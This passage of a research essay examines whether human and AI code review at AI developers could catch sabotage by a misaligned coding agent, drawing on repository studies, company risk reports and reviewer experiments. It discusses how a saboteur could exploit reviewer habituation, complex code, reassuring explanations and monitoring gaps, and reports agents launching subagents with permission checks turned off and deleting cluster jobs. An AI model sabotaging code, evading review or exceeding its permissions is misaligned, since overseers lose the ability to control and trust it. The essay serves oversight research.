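| Only the author, or the person who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |
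| Independent review, if the person who invoked the agent counts as the author | 25.4% | 48.0% |
| Independent review, if that person counts as a reviewer | 65.5% | 48.0% |

Agents' changes get independent review about half as often as people's if the agent's user doesn't count as an independent reviewer, and considerably more often if the user does. Excluding the user seems right for measuring independent review. But a misaligned agent would have to get past its user too, so the 65.5% is also informative as a rough measure of how often anyone left a sign of having looked at the agent's work.

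Independent review has recovered much less than review in general. Agarwal and colleagues think most of the improvement came from people reviewing changes that would previously have gone unreviewed, not from more people joining each review.

### Whether reviewers are looking less closely

The evidence that human review erodes comes mainly from *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026). The study followed 400 people in AIDev who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests, for a total of 11,429 reviews. From the earlier half of each person's reviews to the later half, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews in which they requested changes halved, from 11.2% to 5.6%. From the first tenth to the last tenth, comments on specific lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

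The median wait for a reviewer's response also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues suspect that pull requests were spending longer in a queue and then getting less attention. They call this habituation, meaning that reviewers who have seen a lot of acceptable agent-written code inspect it less carefully.

Another explanation is that the agents improved. All four of the main agents in the study received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. In the same projects, the approval rate for human-written pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while the rate for agents rose. This is some evidence against a general rise in leniency, but it doesn't rule out better agents. The human comparison group had 6,618 pull requests, exactly the size of the one Duma and colleagues started from, so about a sixth of it may have been agents'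 work. If so, the two trends probably differed more than these figures show.

Yu and colleagues rely more on the comments. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their commenting most, and Yu and colleagues argue that a reviewer who had merely come to trust agents would approve more changes but inspect them just as thoroughly. I don't think the data are enough to support this argument, because better code also gives a reviewer less to comment on. Habituation is plausible, but the study doesn't establish it.

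Even well-founded trust is a problem for catching sabotage, because a good record is much better evidence of competence than of the absence of rare, deliberate harm. A reviewer who has approved 100 good changes has good reason to expect the next one to work. But a model that sabotaged one change in a thousand, at random, would still produce 100 clean changes in a row about 90% of the time.

The two trends are compatible, although Agarwal and colleagues describe theirs as the opposite of Yu and colleagues'. Agarwal and colleagues measured whether a merged change got any human review, while Yu and colleagues measured what reviewers did. A team that started glancing at every change would improve on the first measure and get worse on the second. Yu and colleagues' data also stop in July 2025, before most of the recovery. Some evidence on the depth of review points the other way. *Who Pays the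 Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The extra rounds might mean that reviewers were more careful, or just that the code needed more repair.

### What drives review, and one company's experience

Agarwal and colleagues concluded that counts like these don't show what causes them, so they studied what programmers were writing about review. They used 3,100 articles and Reddit threads to build a theory with 26 factors and 67 links between them. It starts with the fact that agents can multiply the amount of code much faster than a team can add reviewers. People then either skim or spend more of their day reviewing, which many find draining. They also learn less about the codebase from shallow reviews, so they become worse at reviewing it later.

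AI-written code is harder to review for two reasons. It tends to look polished, and one programmer warned that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard". Often, too, nobody can explain why it was written the way it was, so the reviewer has to work out its purpose before judging it. Both seem likely to help a saboteur, who needs a harmful change to look ordinary.

Other factors strengthen human review. Reviewers who are suspicious of AI-written code read it more closely, and a team can require a person to read particular kinds of change. AI reviewers could strengthen human review by freeing people to think about design, or weaken it by replacing them. Agarwal and colleagues haven't tested any of these links. They acknowledge that vocal early adopters are overrepresented in their sources and that AI may have written some of the posts.

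Data from inside one company provide good support for the link between volume and workload. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The firm roughly reached its target in April 2026, by which time its own labels attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI.

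Each reviewer eventually handled about twice as many pull requests. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more changes than human review, and the remaining human reviewers more often approved changes without comment. Over much the same months, Agarwal and colleagues saw public projects start reviewing agents' work.

This is only one firm, and it is unusual in that it had no limits on its developers' use of AI tools and a target that rewarded merging. He et al. say it should be read as a favourable case for AI adoption, not as typical of the industry. But an AI company probably has more in common with this firm than with a volunteer project, so when considering sabotage I would give the firm's experience more weight than the recovery on GitHub.

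The firm's code quality did not obviously fall. Developers reversed merged changes at the same rate as before, and the rate of later fixes also stayed flat. This suggests that the lost human attention had not been preventing many noticeable bugs, or that automated review made up for the loss. The flat rates are much weaker evidence about sabotage, because developers reverse only the changes they know to be bad.

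### Flaws found after the merge

In public projects, agents' changes seem to need more correction than people's. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues used an AI judge to identify pull requests that fixed a problem introduced by an earlier one, and checked its decisions against human ones. Within 30 days, 3.68% of agents' merged changes and 2.34% of people's had received a fix. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for people's, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.10 to 2.39.

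The same agent that wrote a faulty change also submitted 69.6% of the fixes, while people submitted 27.4%. "The same agent" here means the same product, such as Codex, and a person may have found the problem and asked for the repair. Still, if an agent both writes and repairs the code, the code can go through the whole process without anyone else reading it closely. This might work well with an honest agent, but it would leave a misaligned one responsible for fixing its own sabotage.

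Risky changes look difficult to identify in advance. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agents' changes that later needed a fix with those that didn't, using four signals visible at the time of the merge, and found that the two groups looked almost the same on those signals. The main exception was that, within a project, changes with many more commits were more likely to need a fix.

In *Trust but Verify?*, Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala (2026) examined security-sensitive files in 4,022 agent-written pull requests. In 38.9% of these, they found at least one "security smell", a pattern that often accompanies a weakness. Most of these smells concerned the integrity of the software supply chain, the outside components and tools a program depends on.

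Their result on leaked credentials, such as passwords left in the code, is more informative about review. Human and automated checks together missed 81.1% of the genuine leaks before the merge. This is discouraging, because a plain-text password should be easier to recognise than a subtle flaw in a program's logic. However, some of these changes may have had no reviewer at all, so the figure may partly reflect missing reviews rather than careless ones. People introduced 67.6% of the leaked credentials, so agents are not the only source of danger in these projects.

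### What the records leave out

GitHub's records can understate how often people review AI-written code. Many experienced developers control the design and watch the agent as it works, so they may have read much of the code before the pull request exists. If they then merge it without comment, most of these studies count it as unreviewed.

The records can also show a human review that may never have happened. From 3 October 2026, Manji's company required every change to its main branch to be approved from an account other than the author's. Excluding those from a bot that updates software components, there were 263 merges up to mid-October, and all of them met the rule. But for 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval was one an agent had submitted through Manji's account, which GitHub recorded as an ordinary approval by him. Some of these approvals passed on his own decisions and others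 were decisions he had left to the agents, and he kept no record of which were which.

The remaining 192 approvals came from the accounts of his two engineers, but these don't guarantee a close human reading either. One engineer told Manji that agents read the code and drafted the reviews, which the engineer checked before posting. This is a real human check, but a person who starts from an agent's findings may miss what the agent missed. A researcher who counted approvals would conclude that all 263 changes had independent review. Nobody knows how many other teams let agents approve changes through people's accounts.

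These uncertainties are worse for AI companies, because the code that trains, tests and monitors their models is mostly private. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) offers the nearest public evidence. It analyses leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026. As these projects produced more code, people wrote fewer review comments per line, and the rate was far lower for automated "fleet" accounts. Comments per line could fall simply because changes got longer. The projects may also be a poor guide to private practice, because they have to handle contributions from strangers, while AI companies mostly review work by their own staff and agents.

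The large datasets also end too early to show the effect of AI reviewers whose approvals can satisfy a project's rules. Agarwal and colleagues' data stop in February 2026 and He and colleagues' in April, before GitHub and Anthropic offered such reviewers. The recovery in public projects might have continued or reversed since then.

None of these studies looked for sabotage, and pull requests alone would rarely reveal it, because they don't show intent. If an agent had successfully sabotaged one of these projects, the change would probably appear in the data as an ordinary merge that never needed a fix. Session transcripts might show what the agent was trying to do, but public repositories seldom include them.

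## Company reports: how AI developers review their own code

Public repositories contain little evidence of how AI companies check the code behind their own models, so the best remaining source is what the companies publish about themselves. Outsiders mostly can't verify the figures and rules they report. Most of these come from Anthropic, which sells a coding agent and so has a commercial reason to report that its own engineers rely on one. Anthropic's risk reports are easier to believe where they describe the company's own failures, since it gains little by inventing them.

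### Who writes the code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of the code merged into the company's codebase at more than 80% as of May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, launched as a research preview in February 2025. By August, Anthropic was describing the share as a "large majority" of the code merged into its production codebases, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

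Google's figure for April 2026 is 75% of new code. "New" code and "merged" code may not be the same, so the gap between the two companies' figures means little. Google also writes a lot of software unrelated to training models, so its figure is a poor guide to Google DeepMind, which develops the company's models.

Anthropic also says its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The same essay also gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025, but output per engineer was flat through 2024 and rose during 2025, so 2024 is the cleaner baseline. If the 80% and the eightfold increase describe the same code, then for every line an engineer merged in 2024, Claude now writes at least 6.4 lines and people write at most 1.6. In that case, people may be writing at least as much code as before, but Claude wrote nearly all of the added code.

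Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and that the eightfold increase in lines of code is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In March 2026 it polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI model. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower than fourfold.

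In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that together made a class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that a person would have needed four years to do it, because fixing other people's bugs means keeping a lot of unfamiliar code in mind. A reviewer who wants to understand such fixes has some of the same difficulty. Anthropic doesn't say who reviewed them. One engineer could have read all 800 over the month's 22 working days, but at ten minutes each, that would have meant reading about 36 fixes in six hours every day, with little time for other work.

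### Who reads it, and whose approval it needs

Anthropic's clearest statement about human review is a short passage in its April risk update. Anthropic wrote there that people review code before it is merged into its shared codebases, and that it follows the change-management practices it had already set out for protecting its models. Anthropic says those codebases contain "some research code" and a "large majority" of the nontrivial code that builds its models or runs its infrastructure.

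As of April, the stated practice was that humans reviewed all code entering a shared codebase. This didn't cover code that never enters one, which includes an unknown amount of research code and a small part of the code used to build models. Of the three small programs considered earlier, the training-data filter and the monitoring alert probably belong in a shared codebase. The evaluation scorer is more likely to be in a researcher's own files, where the rule wouldn't apply.

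The passage doesn't say whether the engineer who asked Claude for a change can also review it. If they can, a company could go from independent review to review by the requester, which is weaker, without changing its rule, because Claude had become the author.

Google's rule has the same ambiguity. As Google described it in 2024, the rule requires an engineer other than the author to approve most source code. If the engineer who instructs an agent counts as the author, a second engineer must still approve that code, but if the agent counts as the author, the instructing engineer's approval might be enough.

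Alongside the human review, an AI reviewer reads proposed changes to Anthropic's codebase before they can merge. Anthropic says it can catch bugs that the company's engineers missed. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the August report, that this reviewer now runs on Claude Opus 4.8, up from Opus 4.6 in April. The upgrade did not close the capability gap between the models writing code and the model reviewing it, because Anthropic's staff were by then also using Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable model kept for internal use.

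thezvi also takes the August report to imply that people no longer do most of Anthropic's internal code reviews. This is his inference, and the evidence he gives for it is thin. The April update described an AI reviewer too, and there it worked in addition to people. *When AI builds itself*, which came out between the two risk reports, still describes engineers as directing and reviewing Claude's work. On the other hand, Anthropic later justified Claude Ship partly by how its own Claude Code team works. The practice may well have changed during 2026, at least in some teams, but Anthropic hasn't clearly said so.

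People also look at the code outside formal approval. In April Anthropic wrote that its staff "do not blindly trust" Mythos Preview and usually review its work, because they know its habitual mistakes, such as writing vulnerable code or overclaiming research results. It also reports that staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less often than they did a year ago. By May 2026 Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks, up from about 26% six months earlier.

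That improvement is probably real, but the success rate could rise partly because users pay less attention. A Claude model judges each session and counts it as a success if the agent clearly did the task without needing corrections, and users who have stopped checking closely make fewer corrections. This effect would be hard to tell apart from better work.

Anthropic expects the pressure on reviewers to grow. It thinks Claude's code was worse than its engineers' in late 2025, is roughly as good now, and will be better within a year, although its staff don't fully agree. It predicts that once the two are equal, people will stop writing code and only review it. If they can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development".

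The forecast seems sound, but it doesn't cover how a company would respond to the bottleneck. It could merge more slowly, hire more reviewers, have people read less of each change, or let an AI system approve some changes alone. The first two take time or money in a competitive industry. The other two take very little of either in the short term, and if Claude's code is as good as an engineer's, the number of visible bugs might not rise. A company that judged its review process by bugs would then have little reason to keep paying human reviewers.

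### An eighth of the attention

If each engineer merges *m* times as many lines as before and spends *r* times as long reading other people's and agents' changes, the average line gets *r*/*m* of the human reading time it used to get. With Anthropic's eightfold increase and no change in reading time, that would be one eighth. Hiring more engineers doesn't change the ratio if the new ones merge and read at the same rates as the old ones.

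The last column of the table is based on the three hours a week that developers at Google spent reviewing code, according to a 2018 study by Sadowski and colleagues. Anthropic's engineers may have spent a different amount of time on review to begin with.

| Lines merged per engineer | Attention per line, reading time unchanged | Attention per line, reading time doubled | Weekly reading needed to keep the old pace |
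|---|---|---|---|
| As before | All of it | Twice as much | 3 hours |
| 4 times as many | One quarter | One half | 12 hours |
| 8 times as many | One eighth | One quarter | 24 hours |

Eight may be too high a multiple, since line counts overstate output. That matters less for estimating reviewers' workload than for estimating productivity, because reviewers have to read wordy code too. If an agent writes twenty lines where an engineer would write ten, the reviewer has twice as much to read even though no more work gets done. Some of the extra lines are presumably repetitive and take seconds to check, though. The fourfold row, which matches the employees' own estimate of their output, is a reasonable milder case.

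The weakest assumption is that reading time hasn't changed, because engineers who no longer type most of their code have more time to read it. An engineer who used to spend 21 hours a week writing code and three reviewing it would need all 24 hours to read eight times as many lines at the old pace, leaving no time to instruct the agents. So even a conscientious engineer would probably fall short, but by much less than a factor of eight.

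However, the person who gave the agent its task would do much of that extra reading, so independent reading could fall to an eighth even while total reading rises. The calculation also leaves out the attention that human authors give to each line as they write it. That attention provided some check, and it has disappeared for most of the new code. The fraction applies only to human readers, since AI reviewers may now read every line.

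An average of one eighth could also mean that engineers glance at every line, or that they read one line in eight as carefully as they did in 2024 and skip the rest. The second habit could be much better for catching sabotage. If the code that trains, tests and monitors models makes up less than an eighth of what a company merges, its engineers could read all of that code carefully without spending more hours on review than they did in 2024.

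To limit human review to the code where it matters most, AI developers would first have to know which code that is, and they would have to give up reading the rest. Maintainers of the public projects that Agarwal and colleagues studied instead mostly reviewed agents' bug fixes and accepted most changes to tests without reading them.

### Permissions and monitoring

Review before merging protects only one route into a company's systems. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* comes closest to an outside view of the others. METR looked at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and found that agents often had an employee's permissions while working with limited real-time oversight. METR's summary lists information from companies about their monitoring among the project's material, so this evidence also depends in part on what the developers chose to share.

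An agent with an employee's permissions can do much of what the employee can do without opening a pull request, perhaps including starting jobs, changing stored data, or deleting things. A reviewer of merged code would not see these actions. Shared permissions can also weaken the review itself, as happened at Manji's company, where agents used his account to approve changes.

In *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic says that twelve months earlier it would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Such access is now routine. The company argues that better safeguards and training have made failures less likely, while the damage a failure could do keeps growing. It accepts this risk because agents can now do work that once took a person or a whole team, so it would lose more by restricting them than it once did.

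This reasoning is standard for accidents but weaker for sabotage. A company can estimate how often its agents make mistakes by watching them work, but it may never have seen them commit sabotage, so it can't easily estimate how often that happens.

Some tasks still require a person. In April, Mythos Preview had no permission to manage access controls, and Anthropic required a second employee to approve requests for access to model weights and other sensitive resources. Anthropic's public description of code review is much less specific than this two-person rule, even though the code includes the programs that determine the next set of weights.

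For most other activity, the company relies on monitoring after the fact. Automated monitors review much of what agents do inside the company, focusing on the most common coding tools and sampling other traffic much more thinly. They pass the most worrying cases to researchers, who read about 50 sessions a week. A separate system monitors training, and the main one does not cover most evaluations. For its most autonomous agents, Anthropic also uses either sandboxes, which limit what a program can reach, or classifiers that can block an action before it happens. In April it had not evaluated either against its sabotage pathways.

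In April, Anthropic wrote that the monitors covered "the majority" of agents' work. The August version, as thezvi quotes it, has "large amounts" instead. The new wording may mean nothing, but it doesn't suggest that coverage had become complete.

### The deleted cluster jobs

According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of Anthropic's August report, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was neither logging the employee's AI use nor covering it with automated monitoring. Old instructions that nobody had revisited led the agent to start further agents with their permission checks turned off. Those agents were also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs, meaning programs running or waiting to run on the cluster.

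Anthropic discovered the deletion because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake. This is plausible, since agents make mistakes far more often than they have been caught in deliberate sabotage. But the company acknowledges that it can't confirm its explanation without a record of what the agent was doing.

The April update mentions two similar events, in which Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted cluster jobs in bulk. A monitor flagged both exchanges, whereas in the August case there was nothing for the monitoring to flag. The next stage of the system, which chooses what researchers see, did not pass the two exchanges on, probably because it prioritises the most serious misbehaviour.

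None of these three deletions was a merged code change, so they aren't evidence that code review failed. Human review of pull requests would not have stopped them, except perhaps if a reviewer had questioned the old instructions. The deletions are relevant to sabotage because Anthropic learned of the August one through a complaint. Missing jobs are easy to notice, and their owners soon complain. If the same unmonitored agent had slightly altered a data filter or an evaluation, nothing would have gone missing, and the company would have had no complaint to prompt an investigation and no log to search.

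Another failure in the August report lasted much longer, and this one went unnoticed. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting left Anthropic's biological-weapons filters off for contractors giving feedback on its models. According to rud.is, the setting also turned off the record of what the filters would have flagged, and about 133 million exchanges went through unfiltered. This was apparently an honest error, but it shows that a safeguard at a leading AI developer can be off for nearly a year without anybody noticing.

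Anthropic could check for misuse in this case because it had kept the transcripts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that an AI model searched them all and flagged 1,197 as high risk. Most of these came from Anthropic's own teams or from people deliberately testing the models. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This answer is fairly convincing, though it came eleven months late, while Anthropic has only a best guess about the deleted jobs.

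Anthropic now has controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping their permission checks, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of its sensitive clusters. Its plan for what it calls an "eyes on everything" state would close much of this gap. The company would keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI systems analyse them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models. According to thezvi, Anthropic intends to finish this by the time its models reach its threshold for automating AI research. Complete logs would have helped a great deal with the deleted jobs. However, they would not restore human review of the code, and the AI systems reading the logs might share the weaknesses of those reviewing the changes.

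### The undisclosed share

None of the four companies in METR's assessment, including Anthropic, appears to have published the share of changes to training, evaluation and monitoring code that take effect before an independent person reads them. That share is the most important number for judging the risk. The 80% and 75% figures are about who writes the code. Anthropic's statement about shared codebases comes closest, but "some research code" could mean nearly all of it or very little. The "large majority" of nontrivial code excludes a minority of that code, as well as any change somebody considered trivial, which might well include a one-line fix to a data filter.

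Companies would need to report the number of such changes left unread as well as the share. If a company merges eight times as many of them and still leaves 5% unread, the share stays the same, but a misaligned model has eight times as many unread changes to choose from.

A useful figure would also exclude approvals by the engineer who instructed the agent, and approvals that an agent submitted through a person's account. The repository studies found that code-hosting records don't reliably identify either kind of approval, so some developers may not know the figure themselves. A company with full logs of its agents' sessions could estimate it by sampling a few hundred merged changes to its training, evaluation and monitoring code and checking who had read each one.

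## Experiments on human reviewers: how often they catch serious flaws

Even if AI companies published how many sensitive changes go unread, how much that number mattered would depend on what a reviewer would have caught. Researchers have studied this by giving people code with known flaws and counting how many they notice. The flaws imitate honest mistakes, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well people would catch sabotage.

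In an experiment published in 2013, Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and none found all seven. More experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some may have scored better because they were more willing to flag code they were unsure about. Edmundson and colleagues thought manual review could be impractical, because several people might have to inspect the same code to find one vulnerability. The security organisation OWASP has a more favourable view, and has called secure code review "probably the single-most effective technique" for identifying security bugs early, according to *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022).

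### Planted vulnerabilities, with and without a warning

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people to review a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' holidays. Of them, 105 had at least three years of professional experience. The researchers told participants that they wanted to improve code review, without mentioning security. Each version of the change contained an ordinary bug and one of two vulnerabilities. Both vulnerabilities arose because the program didn't properly check what a user enters. One was SQL injection, a well-known flaw in which text from a user can act as a command to the database. In the other, the program accepted any whole number as an amount, including negative numbers that benefited the user.

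Of 80 people shown code with an SQL injection flaw, 52 found it (65%). The other 66 were shown code with an unchecked amount, and only 14 found it (21%). The two flaws have the same root cause and similar remedies, so the gap is probably due to how easily reviewers recognize each one. People who found the SQL injection often said that it was common and easy to notice. A flaw in a training-data filter or an evaluation scorer is unlikely to match a textbook pattern, so 21% is the better guide to how often reviewers would catch that kind of sabotage.

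The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what it was, and let those who had missed it look again. Thirteen of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection now found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked amount did. In total, 60 of the 146 people never found the vulnerability, even after being told there was one.

A year later, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, tested a milder prompt on 150 people, most of whom reviewed code daily. They received a 160-line change that registered users on a website. It had two vulnerabilities: an error message that wrote a user's password to a log file, and an outdated method of protecting stored passwords. The researchers gave one group no special instructions and asked the other three to look for security problems. Two of those three groups also received a checklist.

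Of the 33 people without special instructions, one noticed the logged password and seven noticed the outdated method. Of the 41 who were only asked to look for security problems, 19 noticed the password and 25 the outdated method. The checklists did not significantly improve on this, even when every item applied to the change. Braz and colleagues report that the request produced an eightfold increase, but this is a ratio of odds. The detection rate, averaged over the two flaws, rose from 12% to 54%, making it between four and five times as high.

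| Planted flaw | Found in an ordinary review | Found with a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 65% | 81% in total, after a warning that the code had a vulnerability |
| Unchecked amount | 21% | 32% in total, after the same warning |
| Outdated password protection | 21% | 61%, by a separate group asked to look for security problems |
| Password written to a log | 3% | 46%, by the same separate group |
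| Ordinary bug | 52% | No further finds after the warning |

Some reviewers who missed the vulnerabilities lacked the knowledge to recognise them, but others were looking for something else. One said they would "assume there would be some separate security assessment". This assumption may become more common where an AI also reviews every change, since people can easily suppose that the AI has checked security.

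The effect of a simple request is encouraging because making one takes almost no effort. A request to look for sabotage would be harder to write, though, because "look for anything this change does beyond its stated purpose" doesn't bring known patterns to mind the way "look for security problems" does. The effect might also wear off in real work, where serious flaws are rare, whereas everyone in these experiments had a flaw to find. *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes* (2014) examined 267,046 review requests from ten open-source projects and identified 413 vulnerable changes, or about one in 650. Sabotage is presumably much rarer, and a reviewer who looks for it daily for a year without finding any has little reason to keep looking hard.

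### What reviewers notice instead

Reviewers find many defects, but most concern how easy the code is to maintain. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, classified 388 defects from nine industrial reviews and 371 from 23 student reviews. About 75% had no effect on what the software visibly did, and fixing them made the code easier to understand and change. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* found a similar 75:25 split among more than 1,400 changes that came out of reviews in two open-source projects.

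These figures cover only the defects that reviewers found, so they don't measure what share of functional defects the reviewers missed. They suggest that ordinary reviews largely address readability. Such reviews still have some value against sabotage, because a harmful line is harder to explain away in clear code. Mäntylä and Lassenius argue that they are most useful for long-lived software, since tests can't detect code that is merely hard to maintain.

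Reviewers rarely discuss security, even in projects that take it seriously. Braz and colleagues cite a finding that only about 1% of review comments on Chromium, the open-source browser project, concerned potential security flaws. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) studied security defects in the related Chromium OS project because some had escaped its mandatory reviews.

### Long changes and hurried readers

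In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers to review a set of changes and decide whether to accept a proposed revision, which was sometimes wrong. Some developers saw simple code and others saw complex code. Those who saw complex code accepted wrong revisions significantly more often. A misaligned model can presumably get some benefit from this effect without deliberately complicating its code, because real systems are already complex.

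The evidence that small changes improve code review is weaker than their popularity among programmers suggests. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* describes an experiment in which 28 developers reviewed either a large change or the same work split into coherent parts. Those who reviewed the split version reported fewer false problems. This saves time, but it doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers find more real flaws.

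Reading speed limits how much code a reviewer can check. The blog Entropic Thoughts, citing the 2010 book *Making Software*, gives a rule of thumb that reviewers find roughly one defect every ten minutes during their first hour of reviewing each day, if they read fewer than about 50 lines in those ten minutes. The number of defects must depend on the code, so the speed limit is more useful. At 50 lines per ten minutes, the three hours a week that Google's developers once spent on review would cover 900 lines, which an agent can write in a single task.

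In the password experiment, people who spent longer on the review were more likely to notice the logged password, and people with longer interruptions were less likely to. Neither relationship was clear for the outdated password protection. Participants chose how long to spend, so those who took longer may have been better reviewers anyway. In the 2021 experiment, people who had reviewed code more often during the previous year were more likely to find the vulnerability, while years of professional experience made no significant difference. If practice is the reason, engineers who leave most reviews to AI may get worse at the few they still do.

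*An Eye for Trust* (2026) tracked the eye movements of 37 people reviewing patches (small code changes) with different priorities. The priority affected how they reviewed a patch and how good they thought the code was, but not their decisions about reusing it.

### Reading code that an AI wrote

Programmers say they trust AI-written code less than human-written code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, asking each the same questions about human-written and AI-written changes. Of these practitioners, 64.9% initially trusted the AI-written changes less, and 61.1% wanted more evidence before approving one. If some uncertainty remained, 43.9% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one.

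Experiments provide much less support for the idea that this suspicion catches flaws. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study, software engineers looked longer at code labelled as written by a language model but didn't review it more thoroughly. Singh and colleagues likewise found no support for an effect of human or AI labels on reviewers' decisions. In an older experiment that Rahman and colleagues summarise, 37 students accepted machine-labelled changes slightly less often, but the machine was a repair tool that predates today's language models.

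The most favorable result for labeling AI-written code comes from a laboratory study of 28 students by Tang and colleagues. Students who knew that a language model had written the code checked it more and repaired it better. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), their mental workload also rose, and the study used only short fragments of code. At a company where AI writes most of the code, labels would probably have less effect, because nearly every change would have one and reviewers could no longer use them to decide which changes deserve extra effort.

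Developers differ in how carefully they say they check AI-generated code. In METR's trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 75% of the developers said they read every line of AI-generated code. Screen recordings showed them spending about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice. Some had become less careful by the second survey, including one who recalled using the tools "a lot more cautiously" six months earlier, but others said checking took more of their time.

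An engineer who gave an agent its task and then reviews the result may be the least suspicious reviewer. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which 47 people did security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure. The experiment predates today's coding agents, which write better code, but that wouldn't necessarily make users less overconfident.

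An AI reviewer's explanations also affect how often people follow its recommendations. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026) showed 34 people real code changes, each with an AI reviewer's recommendation to accept or reject it. Some recommendations came alone, some with written feedback, and some with both feedback and detailed notes inside the code. People agreed with the AI most often, 89.22% of the time, when they saw the feedback without the notes. Trust was highest, at 3.99 out of 5, when they saw both, but agreement was slightly lower, perhaps because the extra detail gave people something to question. Trust and agreement were both lowest when the recommendation came alone.

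Agreeing with the AI is desirable only when the AI is right, so this result doesn't show which format would help people catch a flaw. The explanations also came from an AI reviewing the code. The risk is greater when the explanation comes from whoever wrote the change, because a misaligned author would want it to reassure reviewers. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether reviewers catch more flaws if they read the code before the author's explanation.

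There is better evidence that an AI's review directs people's attention. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment in which 29 professional developers reviewed programs with or without an automated review to start from. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarises what appears to be the same study. The AI's review changed where developers looked and increased the number of minor problems they found, but not the number of serious ones. It didn't save them time or make them more confident. This supports the earlier concern about reviewers who, like one of Manji's engineers, start from an agent's draft.

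Researchers do not yet know how months of such work affect a reviewer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* calls for controlled studies of fatigue and automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. Until someone runs them, it will remain hard to distinguish the habituation that Yu and colleagues suspected in GitHub's records from improvements in the agents.

### How far the results apply to sabotage

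Detection rates in real reviews could be lower or higher than in these experiments. Participants knew researchers would look at their work, and Braz and colleagues asked them to take it as seriously as possible. The 2021 experiment excluded people who had skipped or skimmed the review, although skimming is common in practice. On the other hand, participants had never seen the codebase and couldn't question the author. The changes they reviewed were also several times longer than the 24 lines typical at Google. A colleague who looks after a system and reads a short change to it might do much better.

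A larger problem is that all these flaws were the sort programmers introduce by accident. Experienced reviewers have seen many of them before, and the researchers chose them partly because reviewers could find them using only the code they were shown. Braz and colleagues checked that two security engineers could find both password flaws. A saboteur has no reason to choose flaws that reviewers can find this way, so the detection rates in the table, though low, are probably still too high for sabotage by a capable model.

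### Whether a chance of being caught would restrain a model

These experiments can't measure whether review deters people from adding flaws deliberately, because the researchers wrote the flaws themselves. For a human insider, deterrence could matter more than detection.

Suppose the author of a piece of code gains *G* if their sabotage succeeds and loses *L* if it is exposed. A reviewer finds the flaw with probability *q* and, having found it, recognises it as deliberate with probability *s*. If the flaw is found but taken for a mistake, the author neither gains nor loses. An author who weighs only expected gains and losses will hold back if *qsL* is greater than (1 − *q*)*G*. If *q* is 20% and *s* is 100%, *L* must be more than four times *G*. An employee who could lose a career or go to prison may well face a loss that large, so even a reviewer who misses four flaws out of five could deter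 them.

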